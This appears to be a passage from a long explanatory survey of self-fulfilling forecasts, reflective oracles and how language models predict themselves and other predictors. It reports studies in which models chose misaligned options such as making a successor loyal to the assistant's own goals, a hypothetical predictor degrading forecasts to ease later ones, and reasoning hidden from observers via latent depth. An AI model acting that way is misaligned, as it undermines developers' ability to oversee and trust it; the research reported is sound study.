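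Repeated updating avoids this incentive, and prediction markets can largely avoid it too. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each trader has a small share of the total weight, no single trader can profit much by moving the outcome, and the equilibrium price is close to a fixed point.

### Programs that predict each other

So far the solver has known the response map. When predictors are programs that examine one another, the map consists of predictions, and a program can be written to contradict any prediction about it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a device that gives consistent answers even then, called a reflective oracle. In computer science, an oracle is a hypothetical device that programs can query for answers they may be unable to compute. A reflective oracle takes a program, an input and a number *p*, and returns whether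 the program outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. That program may query the same oracle.

The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above *p* and "no" if it is below. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random. This exception resolves the paradox of a program that queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite. A fixed "yes" makes the program output 0, and a fixed "no" makes it output 1, so both are wrong. If the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so the random answer is allowed.

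The same exception would give the social-distancing example a self-consistent prediction. If policy makers flip a coin whenever the forecast is exactly one half, the probability of many cases is also one half, so the forecast is correct. Randomising at the threshold puts a point on the diagonal where the graph would otherwise jump over it.

At the threshold bank, however, a reflective oracle has too many consistent answers. Suppose a program representing the bank queries the oracle about whether the program's own probability of failure is above 0.4, then fails with probability 0.70 after a "yes" and 0.02 after a "no". Always answering "yes" is consistent, and so is always answering "no". Answering "yes" about 56% of the time is also consistent, because it makes the probability of failure exactly 0.4. The definition guarantees that the oracle's answers are consistent but doesn't determine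 whether depositors run.

Leike and colleagues prove that a program can approach a reflective oracle in the limit, although no ordinary program can compute one. Their algorithm lists all possible queries. At stage *k* it assigns rough answers to the first *k* of them, runs the programs involved for *k* steps, and checks for contradictions. If it can't extend its current answers consistently, it backtracks and tries others. Every answer eventually settles, though nobody can tell when. Where several oracles are possible, the one it approaches depends on which candidates it tries first, so this method also involves an arbitrary starting choice.

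Leike and colleagues use the oracle to solve a problem about priors. Suppose several agents each start with a prior over how the others behave, and update it as they interact. A prior contains a "grain of truth" if it gives some probability to what the others really do. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that agents with such priors learn to predict each other in a known repeated game and end up close to an equilibrium. Such priors are hard to find because each agent's best behaviour depends on its own prior, and may not be among the behaviours that the other agents consider possible.

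The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows the difficulty. One set of strategies consists of those that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. An agent that expects its opponent to use a strategy from this set has a best response in the same set. But if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response to the larger set falls outside it. Adding that response changes the agents' beliefs, which changes their best responses again. Leike and colleagues avoid this regress by using the set of all strategies that a program can carry out with a reflective oracle, which contains every computable strategy and the best responses to priors over the set itself.

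A grain of truth does not guarantee good results when the agents also have to learn the game. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues describe priors that put a high probability on permanent zero reward after any departure from a given routine. With these priors, one player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the other always plays heads and wins only a third of the time. The losing player could easily do better, but it never tries anything else, so it never discovers that its belief is false. Agents that use Thompson sampling act for a while as if one randomly drawn hypothesis were true. They explore enough to avoid this problem and converge to near-equilibrium play. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) builds on these methods and constructs an agent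 that also has consistent beliefs about its own behaviour.

### A prior that includes its own predictions

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, turn the same idea into a single predictor. It averages over all programs that could be generating its observations, with more weight on simpler ones. These programs describe entire worlds, including the agent that makes the predictions. They can also query an oracle about the predictor's own probabilities, so some of them contain agents that use the very same predictor. In symbols, the predictor is

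*ρ* = Σ *w*(*M*) *λ*(*M*)

where *w*(*M*) is the prior weight of program *M* and *λ*(*M*) is the distribution of observations and actions that *M* produces. The right-hand side depends on *ρ*, because the programs can ask about it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent *ρ* exists for every suitable choice of weights and call it a reflective universal inductor. In any world that its programs can describe, its forecasts become accurate as evidence accumulates.

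This construction combines a prior over programs with a fixed point. Consistency determines the programs' predictions about one another, with no depth cutoff. But someone still has to choose the prior's weights, and Meulemans and colleagues don't know whether those weights determine a unique *ρ*. All agents that use the inductor also have to share the same prior. Reflective oracles allow different priors, but they arbitrarily assign the probability of programs that never finish, which the inductor avoids.

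An agent that predicts its own actions along with everything else can treat its choice as evidence about what its copies will do. In a prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents of this kind, each expects the other to make the same choice, so both cooperate. Such an agent would not mistakenly treat a copy's forecast as an independent source of uncertainty, but it can fail in other ways. Meulemans and colleagues show that for any fixed policy, some prior makes following that policy look best, because the agent treats any departure from it as evidence that it is in a bad world.

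No computer can run this inductor. Meulemans and colleagues see a practical analogue in a neural network trained on data from agents that predict each other. The network always returns an answer because it doesn't explicitly simulate the agents. If its answers are imperfect, it could reason through the mutual prediction for a few levels, which adds computation but no new information. On this view, truncated simulation is a way to correct a rough estimate of the fixed point, with the network's initial answer as the base prediction. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that whether ordinary training produces networks that approximate such a predictor is still an open problem.

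### Is approximation safer?

The reason to approximate is that a base prediction doesn't depend on which outcome would be easiest to predict. The table compares deep truncated simulation, started from two different base predictions, with a forecaster that minimises expected squared error. Each entry is the chance of a failure or run once the forecast is public.

| Bank | Best-scoring forecast | Truncation, base 0.10 | Truncation, base 0.50 |
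|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 2% | 2% | 70% |
| Weaker bank, same threshold | 98% | 30% | 98% |
| Smooth curve | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| Mild depositors | 80% | 60% | 60% |

Truncation does better in most of these examples, but a base of 0.50 leads to a run at both banks with a threshold. Truncation avoids a systematic pull towards predictable outcomes, but it does not protect against bad ones.

Even the claim that approximation has no such pull is open to doubt. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), John Maxwell discussed the Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary prediction machine from a story by the AI researcher Abram Demski. Suppose the machine simulates a weaker version of itself, which simulates a still weaker one, until the innermost version crashes. The level above predicts a world in which the machine has crashed, the next level predicts a world that has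 received that prediction, and so on. Maxwell argued that each layer brings the forecast closer to a fixed point, although the machine never searches for one. This is true for the mild depositors but not for *f*(*q*) = 1 − *q*.

Repeated use can have the same effect. If operators keep asking the same question and give the machine its earlier answers, the reply may change each time until one happens to be stable. A machine that predicted this process could give the final answer immediately.

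Another participant in the debate showed how such a process can drift towards predictability. Suppose that predicting A makes A happen 99% of the time, and predicting B makes B happen every time. The machine treats its forecasts as having no influence on the outcome. It estimates how often A occurs and predicts A that often. If it starts at 50% and fully adopts the observed frequency after each batch of forecasts, its estimate falls by 1% of its value each time, reaching 18% after 100 batches and eventually approaching zero. The machine has no built-in preference for B, and the drift occurs because B is slightly more likely than A to happen once predicted.

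Maxwell's main argument is that the prior itself can lead a machine to a self-consistent prediction. A machine that doesn't model its own workings may still have learned that "its predictions always seem to come true". If it considers a story in which it forecasts X and the forecast causes Y, the story conflicts with this belief. It therefore changes the forecast to Y, works out what that would cause, and repeats this until the forecast and the outcome agree. The machine only needs to believe in some highly accurate forecaster whose advice people follow, even if it doesn't recognise that forecaster as itself.

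The threshold bank shows how much this belief can change an answer. Suppose a model's prior gives a 70% chance that the forecaster will publish 0.10, and 10% each to 0.02, 0.50 and 0.70. Averaging the response map over this prior gives 0.156. If the model also assumes that the forecast must be correct, that rules out 0.10, the most likely forecast, and leaves only the fixed points, 0.02 and 0.70, with equal weight. The answer then rises to 0.36.

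The prediction also depends on how the model searches. Suppose that forecasts of 0.30 and 0.98 are equally likely for the weaker bank. The most probable combination of forecast and outcome is then a forecast of 0.98 followed by failure, with probability 0.49. A forecast of 0.30 followed by survival has probability 0.35. A model that searches for the most probable combination therefore settles on failure, as the solver optimizing for a good score did. A model that samples combinations in proportion to their probability would produce the 0.30 forecast and survival about a third of the time.

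Maxwell conceded in the replies that such a search might not work reliably. Changing the forecast to match the outcome makes a story more plausible, and so does changing the outcome to follow from the forecast, but each change can undo the other. Maxwell still expected good search methods to end at fixed points, since these are among the most plausible stories. One possible mechanism was beam search, which extends many candidate texts at once and discards the least probable. If each candidate contains a different forecast, beam search would tend to discard those whose forecasts turn out false.

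A prior can even determine which fixed point a model predicts. A participant imagined that the machine, viewing a certain metal box from the outside, believes the box makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. The machine doesn't know that it is the box. To predict the box's output, it works out which prophecies would be self-fulfilling and picks the one that leads to the most paperclips. It then gives that answer, which comes true and confirms its belief. In the threshold bank example, a model that expects forecasters like itself to publish the most alarming correct number would similarly publish 0.70 and be right.

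Maxwell had argued earlier that a predictor has no reason to solve for a self-consistent prediction by default. A stock analyst who checks whether a column will still be true after investors have read it is taking a step that plain prediction doesn't include. Others replied that a model might represent itself because reusing its own prediction machinery takes less space than storing a separate description. They also argued that training on outcomes that the model's forecasts influenced would favour models that find fixed points. Maxwell agreed with the point about training but said it described a different kind of system.

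As a remedy, Maxwell suggested asking about worlds in which people ignore the forecasts of the machine and of any other highly accurate predictor. A related proposal was for a system that doesn't model itself and answers only questions about worlds without such predictors, which drew the reply "Could work." Another comment warned that a system told to minimise prediction error might do so across all its forecasts, which would give it a reason to make one forecast worse if that made later ones easier. A reply said that careful construction should make this relatively easy to avoid, but nobody in the exchange described how.

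## What training teaches a language model about other predictions

A language model that limits the recursion with a prior has to get that prior from its training. To answer the question about the bank well, it would need to learn how depositors react to forecasts, which forecasts other predictors tend to publish, and whether its own answer will also be published. Training text contains plenty of evidence about depositors and forecasters, but none about the effects of the model's own answer.

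### Why pretraining leaves the question open

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict each next piece of text that already exists, so its predictions cannot change that text. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the training data give the model no incentive to account for its own influence on the world, and no incentive to ignore it either, because the data contain no case in which the model's prediction should have changed something and didn't. How the model behaves when its predictions can affect the world therefore depends on how it generalises. Several rules fit the training text equally well, and the model could have learned any of them.

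Suppose models A and B learn from the same archive of reports on troubled banks, in which 30% of forecasters published a 0.70 probability of failure and the rest published 0.02. Both models learn these frequencies. When asked about a bank next year, model A still treats the forecast as someone else's and answers 0.224. Model B treats old reports the same way, but assumes that forecasters will publish its own answer in any report written after its release, so it answers 0.02 or 0.70. The two models score identically in training, so which one training produces depends only on which rule the network learns more easily.

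A model could still learn to reason about predictions from its training text. Hubinger and colleagues note that this text probably includes predictions by earlier models, as well as passages in which people account for their own and others' predictions when working out what will happen. For example, a central banker might explain that warning of a panic could cause one. A model that imitates such reasoning might apply it to its own predictions.

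Some of the training text may also show how people acted on forecasts from a close predecessor of the model. Hubinger and colleagues consider this similar to self-reference. But the text is fixed before the new model learns from it, so the model can learn what effects its predecessor's forecasts had without learning whether its own will have the same effects.

The argument applies to pretraining. Developers usually then train the model on its own output, and at that stage its earlier words do affect its later input.

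### Learning from records how people react

Past records are not always enough to learn how people react to forecasts. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) worked out when they are. In their setup, a predictor sees features *x*, such as a bank's accounts, and publishes a prediction *q*. The outcome depends on both, so the response map becomes *f*(*x*, *q*), the average outcome for a case with features *x* if someone set the forecast to *q*.

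The difficulty is that forecasters usually calculate *q* from *x* by a fixed rule, so the records contain only one forecast for each set of accounts. Suppose *x* measures a bank's weakness from 0 to 1, the true map is 0.2*x* + 0.5*q*, and the forecaster publishes *q* = 0.4*x*. Every forecast is then correct, because 0.2*x* + 0.5 × 0.4*x* = 0.4*x*. At least three rules fit the records perfectly, but they disagree about what would happen if a new forecaster published 0.8 for a bank with *x* = 0.5:

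| Rule | What it implies about forecasts | Predicted chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4*x* | They have no effect | 0.2 |
| 0.2*x* + 0.5*q* | They have some effect | 0.5 |
| *q* | They always come true | 0.8 |

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that when the prediction is a fixed function of the features, no number of such records is enough to recover the map without further assumptions. John Maxwell's imaginary machine had learned that its predictions always seem to come true, but it may have been mistaken, because an accurate forecaster's record supports that belief even where it is false.

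Mendler-Dünner and colleagues demonstrated the problem by adding simulated reactions to predictions to US census data on income. They fitted a model to data collected under one predictor and tested it under another. When the original predictor was a fixed linear function of the features, the fitted model attributed the whole outcome to the prediction and made larger errors than a model fitted without the predictions.

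Leaving the predictions out also increases error when the forecaster changes. If each unit of forecast raises the outcome by α, the mean squared error increases by α² times the mean squared difference between the old and new forecasts. With α = 0.5 and forecasts that differ by 0.2, the increase is 0.01.

Random variation in the forecasts solves the problem with the fewest assumptions. If the forecaster adds noise, banks with the same accounts receive different forecasts, and comparing these banks shows the effect of the forecasts. In the simulations, even a small amount of noise was enough. But the comparison only covers forecasts that the noisy predictor might have published. If a forecaster never goes above 0.3, nobody can learn from its records that depositors run at 0.4. Deliberate randomness can also be unacceptable, since a lender who randomised credit predictions would charge people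 random interest rates.

A forecaster's rule can also reveal the effect of the forecasts if it is more complicated than the direct effect of the features. If the forecaster publishes 0.4*x* + 0.1*x*², failures follow 0.4*x* + 0.05*x*². Anyone who knows that the direct effect of the accounts is linear can attribute the *x*² term to the forecasts and divide 0.05 by 0.1 to recover the 0.5. Someone who doesn't know this can't tell whether the *x*² term comes from the forecasts or the accounts.

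The third solution applies when forecasts come in a few categories, such as "safe" and "at risk". Banks just on either side of the dividing line have almost the same accounts, so a sudden jump in failures at the line must come from the label. The jump shows the label's effect only for banks near the line, unless the effects of the accounts and the label add together, in which case it shows the effect for all banks.

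Language models provide some of the necessary randomness because they usually sample their answers. Two people who ask the same question about a bank might receive predictions of 0.35 and 0.45. Later models could learn from the difference only if their training text records which answer each person received and what happened next. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that datasets rarely include the predictions people saw. They also assume that a prediction about one case does not affect another, which is doubtful for banks, since a run on one can frighten depositors at others.

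### Expecting a weaker player to finish the game

A model can also base its expectations on whoever produced its training data, even when it is predicting its own actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that take whatever action a predictive model expects from a player who goes on to succeed.

In one example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, so choosing them is the best strategy. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses.

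Suppose the model learns from players who choose at random. One eighth of them play three diamonds and win, and one quarter start with a heart and win. Two thirds of the winners started with a heart, so a model that imitates winners starts with a heart two thirds of the time. But the model would be certain to win if it started with a diamond, because every winner who started that way went on to play two more diamonds. Its opening move reflects how random players would continue, although the model itself would continue perfectly. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

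Here, the players in the training data give the model something like a base prediction of its own later moves. Retraining the model on its winning games replaces that prediction with a better one. Half of those games start with a diamond, so the next model opens with a diamond half the time. Later models do so with probabilities of 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9, because each round of retraining doubles the odds. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process always converges to an optimal strategy in games of finite length, as long as the original players take every action some of the time.

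In a test of the idea, a network of 2.7 million parameters learned from all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and then played to win against a random opponent. With a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½, it averaged 0.71 when it moved first. After two rounds of retraining on 10,000 of its own games, it averaged 0.83. Its score when moving second rose from 0.62 to 0.68, although it had moved first in all the retraining games. However, incoherence did not fall steadily. When the network moved first, the measure went from 4.5 to 4.0 and then to 4.6. This doesn't contradict the theory, which only requires incoherence to vanish in the limit, but the experiment is better evidence that retraining improves play than that the improvement comes from removing incoherence.

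Douglas and colleagues also examined a failure that earlier researchers had called auto-suggestive delusion, in which a model treats its own guess as evidence. They trained a network on experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the other five varied, and only the experts knew their settings. The network learned to predict that the lock would open once an expert had set the last switches. When it set those switches by guessing, it still predicted that the lock would open. Training the network on its own attempts, including the failures, reduced a measure of this false confidence from 1.39 to 0.18 but barely changed its success rate, which went from 16% to 17%.

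The same mistake could affect forecasts. Human forecasters who publish a 0.70 chance that a bank will fail usually have a reason. A language model that happens to write "0.70" in an imagined article might therefore go on to describe hidden losses at the bank, as if a well-informed forecaster had chosen the number.

These experiments measure expectations about actions, including the model's own later actions. They come close to measuring a prior over predictions, but no player reads or anticipates another player's forecast. The networks are also tiny, and Douglas and colleagues leave tests on full-scale language models to future work.

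### Text about AI

To predict other AI systems, a language model can also draw on what people have written about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how much this text matters. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of words) and varied only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

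The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in one group of questions but not those in a second group.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, matching documents | Misaligned choices, no matching documents |
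|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The stories of good behaviour affected answers to unfamiliar questions as much as to familiar ones. The stories of bad behaviour had a small effect that did not extend to unfamiliar questions, so the models were not simply copying whatever appeared most in their training data.

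Some of the difference survived post-training, when developers teach a model to be helpful and safe. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with stories of good behaviour. Surprisingly, the model trained with stories of bad behaviour also ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to remove in post-training.

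Adding stories of good behaviour only at the end of base training worked almost as well as spreading them throughout, with about a tenth as many stories. After post-training, the rate of misaligned choices was 15% with the late stories and 13% with stories spread throughout. The researchers could do only one training run per condition, and the questions were simple choices between two options.

They describe the questions as measuring how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave, and call the underlying distribution of behaviours an "alignment prior". This is close to the prior Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, since the model relies on a general expectation about AI systems instead of simulating one. But it covers moral choices, and the experiment does not show whether training text changes expectations about AI forecasts in the same way. If it does, a modest number of stories about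 AI systems predicting bank failures could raise a model's base prediction above 0.4, and its published answer could then help cause a bank run.

### How well models predict themselves

A model predicting a copy of itself might do better than these general expectations if it has some information about its own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) found evidence that models can learn to do this. They trained one model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, and a second model to predict the same properties from records of the first model's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate, which Binder and colleagues took as a sign that it had privileged access to information about itself.

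Researchers disagree about what causes this advantage. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic discusses a rival explanation, that models predict similar models better and each model is most similar to itself. Lindsey accepts that models are better at modelling themselves, but thinks this comes from having the same learned concepts and involves no awareness of their own processing. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel note that the result is also consistent with a model simulating its own forward pass, the computation that produces its next word. They argue that this would not count as introspection in the strong sense. The distinction matters less for recursive prediction, because a model that could simulate its own forward pass could use that simulation to predict a copy's answer.

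Later experiments on privileged access have had mixed results, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found evidence for it. Models predicted another model's behaviour better when given that model's own written explanations than when given explanations from models of other families, even when those models were stronger.

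*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) found no consistent advantage. The study tested models on nine kinds of question about their own behaviour, such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a maths problem. Adding a short misleading statement to the prompt changed the answer to 622 in nine of ten trials for GPT-5.5 and all ten for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models had predicted that the edit would make no difference.

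Training improved the overall scores of three smaller models, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also reports large gains from training models to predict how prompt edits affect their answers. But when Zeng and colleagues trained models to predict each other as well, Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. Qwen and GPT-OSS-20B, however, each had an advantage over the other in predicting itself. General ability therefore seems to matter at least as much as being the model whose behaviour is predicted. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) tries to separate the two by testing models on their arbitrary preferences, which a stronger model cannot predict just by being better at the task.

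In one error that Zeng and colleagues describe, a model predicted its own code from what programmers usually write, using this prior in place of simulation. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely its solution to a programming problem was to use any of a list of standard functions. It answered 92%, reasoning that one of them, `max()`, was the usual choice for this kind of problem. Only one of its five solutions used any of them. The researchers picked this single example to illustrate a failure, but a larger study found much the same pattern.

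Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested nine models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They measured how often each model showed certain behaviors, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objected, in different situations. They then asked the model to predict these rates for itself and for "capable AI agents in general". The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the differences between situations perfectly, and 0 would mean that they did not track them at all.

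| Information given | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Other models asked about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

A model's statements about itself predicted its behaviour no better than its statements about AI in general. Other models' statements about themselves predicted it slightly better, and the average of those models' actual behaviour had a correlation of 0.53 with it. A model's predictions about itself had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. The largest models, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the data could not rule out a small improvement.

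On tests where a high rate of the behaviour was harmful, though, models given only a description predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a shared picture of AI assistants from text about them, and that questions about "you" add a favourable bias. Of these experiments, theirs comes closest to measuring the prior a model would use for other AI systems, although the models predicted rates of behaviour rather than published forecasts.

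Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the training from *Looking Inward* on four models. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy in predicting properties of its next response to unfamiliar kinds of prompt rose from 46% to 74%. Its descriptions of its general tendencies hardly improved, and the correlation rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar tentatively suggest that the computation that produces a response already contains information about that response, so training only has to teach the model to report it, whereas a tendency across many situations does not appear in any single computation.

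In the bank's case, if a forecaster asks a copy of the model the same question, the model has to predict a single response from that copy, and training can improve that skill. If the model instead needs a prior over what systems like itself publish about many banks, it has to estimate a general tendency. It would probably base that estimate on its picture of AI assistants, and might expect them to be more careful or accurate than they are.

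### Training a model on descriptions of itself

Developers could try to correct a model's poor self-description by training it on records of its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar tried this and ran into a fixed-point problem, because the training also changed the behaviour the model was learning to describe. Gemma 4 31B's behaviour changed little, and after one round the model was close to a fixed point, where its predictions would match its behaviour after training. Llama 3.3 70B's behaviour changed about five times as much, and its predictions partly described its behaviour before training.

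This resembles the repeated retraining that Perdomo and colleagues analysed. The self-description corresponds to the forecast, and the response map gives the behaviour that results from training on it. If the map's slope is shallow enough, repeatedly measuring the behaviour and retraining should bring the self-description and the behaviour into agreement. Blandfort and Pawar report only one round for each model, so it is unknown whether the process would converge for Llama. The improvements also did not carry over to most other kinds of behaviour.

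Some researchers expect better self-models to develop without such training. A 2026 argument for treating language models as self-predictors starts from the observation that predicting people often means predicting what they expect of you. Post-training rewards models for meeting users' expectations, so it should also push them to represent themselves. On this view, an action is a prediction, such as "I will pick up the glass", that becomes more likely to come true because the predictor believes it. The argument does not yet have a complete mathematical model, and Blandfort and Pawar measured weak self-knowledge, which is evidence against today's models already representing themselves accurately.

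One reply to the argument suggested that such a hierarchy of beliefs would stop at a learned, easily computed estimate of what oneself or another would do. The comparison was with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go by looking ahead a limited number of moves and then relying on a trained estimate of who is winning. Training can adjust such an estimate towards the results of deeper searches. A language model's base prediction could form in a similar way, in which case it would already include some of the reasoning that the depth limit appears to cut off.

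## How many levels language models can carry out

A learned estimate can replace some of the reasoning about other predictors, but a model has to compute any further levels itself. In a truncated simulation, it has to compute them in order, because it can't apply the response map to *p*₂ before it knows *p*₂. Extra processors therefore can't speed this up by computing the levels in parallel.

Some response maps allow shortcuts. If the map is a straight line, one formula gives the answer at any depth, and at the bank with the sharp threshold, nothing changes after the first level. The smooth curve for bank runs has no convenient formula. A single expression for ten levels would be a polynomial of degree 3¹⁰, or 59,049, so in practice a model that starts from 0.5 has to calculate each level in turn (0.476, 0.446, 0.410 and so on).

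### Layers and written steps

Most language models are transformers, networks that pass every token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use only the results of the layers below it, so a single forward pass allows a limited number of steps. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, removes this limit because each token the model writes goes back in at the bottom of the stack, and later passes can build on it. For example, once the model has written the result of one level, 0.476, it can use it to calculate the next, 0.446.

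*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much a model can do between one piece of readable text and the next by counting the simple operations in the longest chain where each needs the result of the one before. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step, so summing 4,096 numbers in pairs counts as 12. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the paper's upper bounds range from 4,490 with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 with 27 billion. One application of the smooth bank-run curve takes four such operations in a row, so even the lower figure would allow more than 1,000 levels. But a network would have to learn to use its layers this way, and trained models carry out far fewer levels.

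*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) reports that this depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly. On the paper's similar measure, no open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. The paper quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4. Other designs could go much deeper. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes anything, and a latent-reasoning model feeds its internal states back in without turning them into text. Such a model could work through many levels of prediction without an observer seeing the levels or the base prediction.

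Two theoretical results explain why stacking functions uses up layers. The first, in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), covers a single layer that receives two functions over *n* items, along with an item *x*, and has to find *f*(*g*(*x*)). Suppose the layer has *H* attention heads, which gather information from other positions in the text, and represents each token by *d* numbers of *p* bits. It can't solve the problem in every case if

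*H*(*d* + 1)*p* < *n* log *n*

In the proof, Faye knows *f*, Grace knows *g* and Xavier knows *x*. Faye and Grace can send information to Xavier but not to each other. Faye doesn't know which item *g*(*x*) is, so she has to describe nearly all of *f*, which takes about *n* log *n* bits. For a layer with 32 heads, 4,096 numbers per token and 16 bits per number, the limit applies only once *n* reaches about 124,000, so it doesn't rule out solving smaller problems.

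*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the idea to the deeper networks that language models use. For any fixed *L*, a network with *L* layers can compose *L* functions over an input of *n* tokens only if its width grows as a power of *n*. One more layer makes the task exponentially easier, and the paper proves a similar advantage for chain of thought. Unlike earlier results for networks with several layers, this one doesn't rely on unproven conjectures.

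Both theorems cover arbitrary functions and require a correct answer every time. A response map is usually one simple function that the model applies repeatedly, and the model may have already learned it in training. The theorems therefore give a reason to expect that more levels require more layers, but we can't use them to determine how many levels a particular model can carry out.

### What models manage without writing

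Most evidence on unwritten reasoning comes from questions in which one fact leads to the next, such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death?" The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon, and it must answer immediately.

Earlier models did poorly on such questions unless they had memorised the answer or found a shortcut. In January 2026, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. Both declines are close to what we would expect if every link between facts had the same chance of success, since 0.60² is 0.36 and 0.31² is about 0.10. If that pattern continued, Gemini 3 Pro would answer about 8% of six-hop questions. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures probably understate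 the current limit, but they show how quickly accuracy can fall as failures at each link compound.

The skill also seems to develop late in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which models had to give a person's year of birth when the answer depended on an intermediate person. Every model scored at least 99% on the one-hop version. On the two-hop version, most scored near chance, and only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

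Whether a model can combine two facts also depends on how it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, but could combine an invented fact with a natural one. A model that learned from one set of documents how depositors react, and from another what forecasters publish, might similarly fail to combine the two unless it wrote out the intermediate step.

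These tests measure recall of facts, not predictions about predictors. Reapplying a familiar response map may be easier than recalling a new fact at every step, or harder if the map involves arithmetic.

### Models that call themselves

Written reasoning is also limited, because the text has to fit in the model's context window. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, study a model that can pause, pass a smaller question to a fresh copy of itself and receive only the answer. Each copy can do the same. A model could run a truncated simulation this way by asking a copy what the other predictor will say. That copy could ask another copy the next question down, and the innermost copy would return the base prediction.

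Yang and colleagues work out which problems such a model could solve if its context grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Without nested calls, it can solve only problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. With a fixed maximum depth of nesting, it can solve everything solvable with polynomial memory, but a model that periodically summarises its own notes can solve the same problems. With unlimited nesting, it can solve problems that take exponential time, which most computer scientists believe is a larger class. The theorems assume an idealised form of attention and establish that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. The nesting may have to be exponentially deep, and repeated questions can increase the total amount of text.

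A limit on nesting does not necessarily limit the number of levels in a prediction. With one predictor at each level, the model can start from the base and work upwards, remembering only the latest prediction and how many levels it has completed. Nesting becomes more useful when each predictor consults several others and each consultation involves a different question, because the model then has to keep track of many unfinished calculations.

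Yang and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning a model with 3 billion parameters on logic puzzles that require backtracking. It correctly answered 98% of easy puzzles, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, though it had not trained on hard puzzles. On the hard puzzles, guessing would give 50%, and GPT-4o with ordinary prompting scored 49%. In a second test, small models had to reproduce a solver's search through Go positions on a 4×4 board. On searches longer than those in training, the recursive model reproduced 38.5% exactly, compared with 1% for a model that wrote everything in one sequence.

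Language models still have difficulty extending a procedure to greater depths than those in training. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2026) eases the problem by splitting the work between two models. One finds a part of a nested expression that is ready to solve, and the other replaces that part with its value. These steps repeat, so neither model has to handle the whole expression at once.

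### Prompting a model to simulate its opponents

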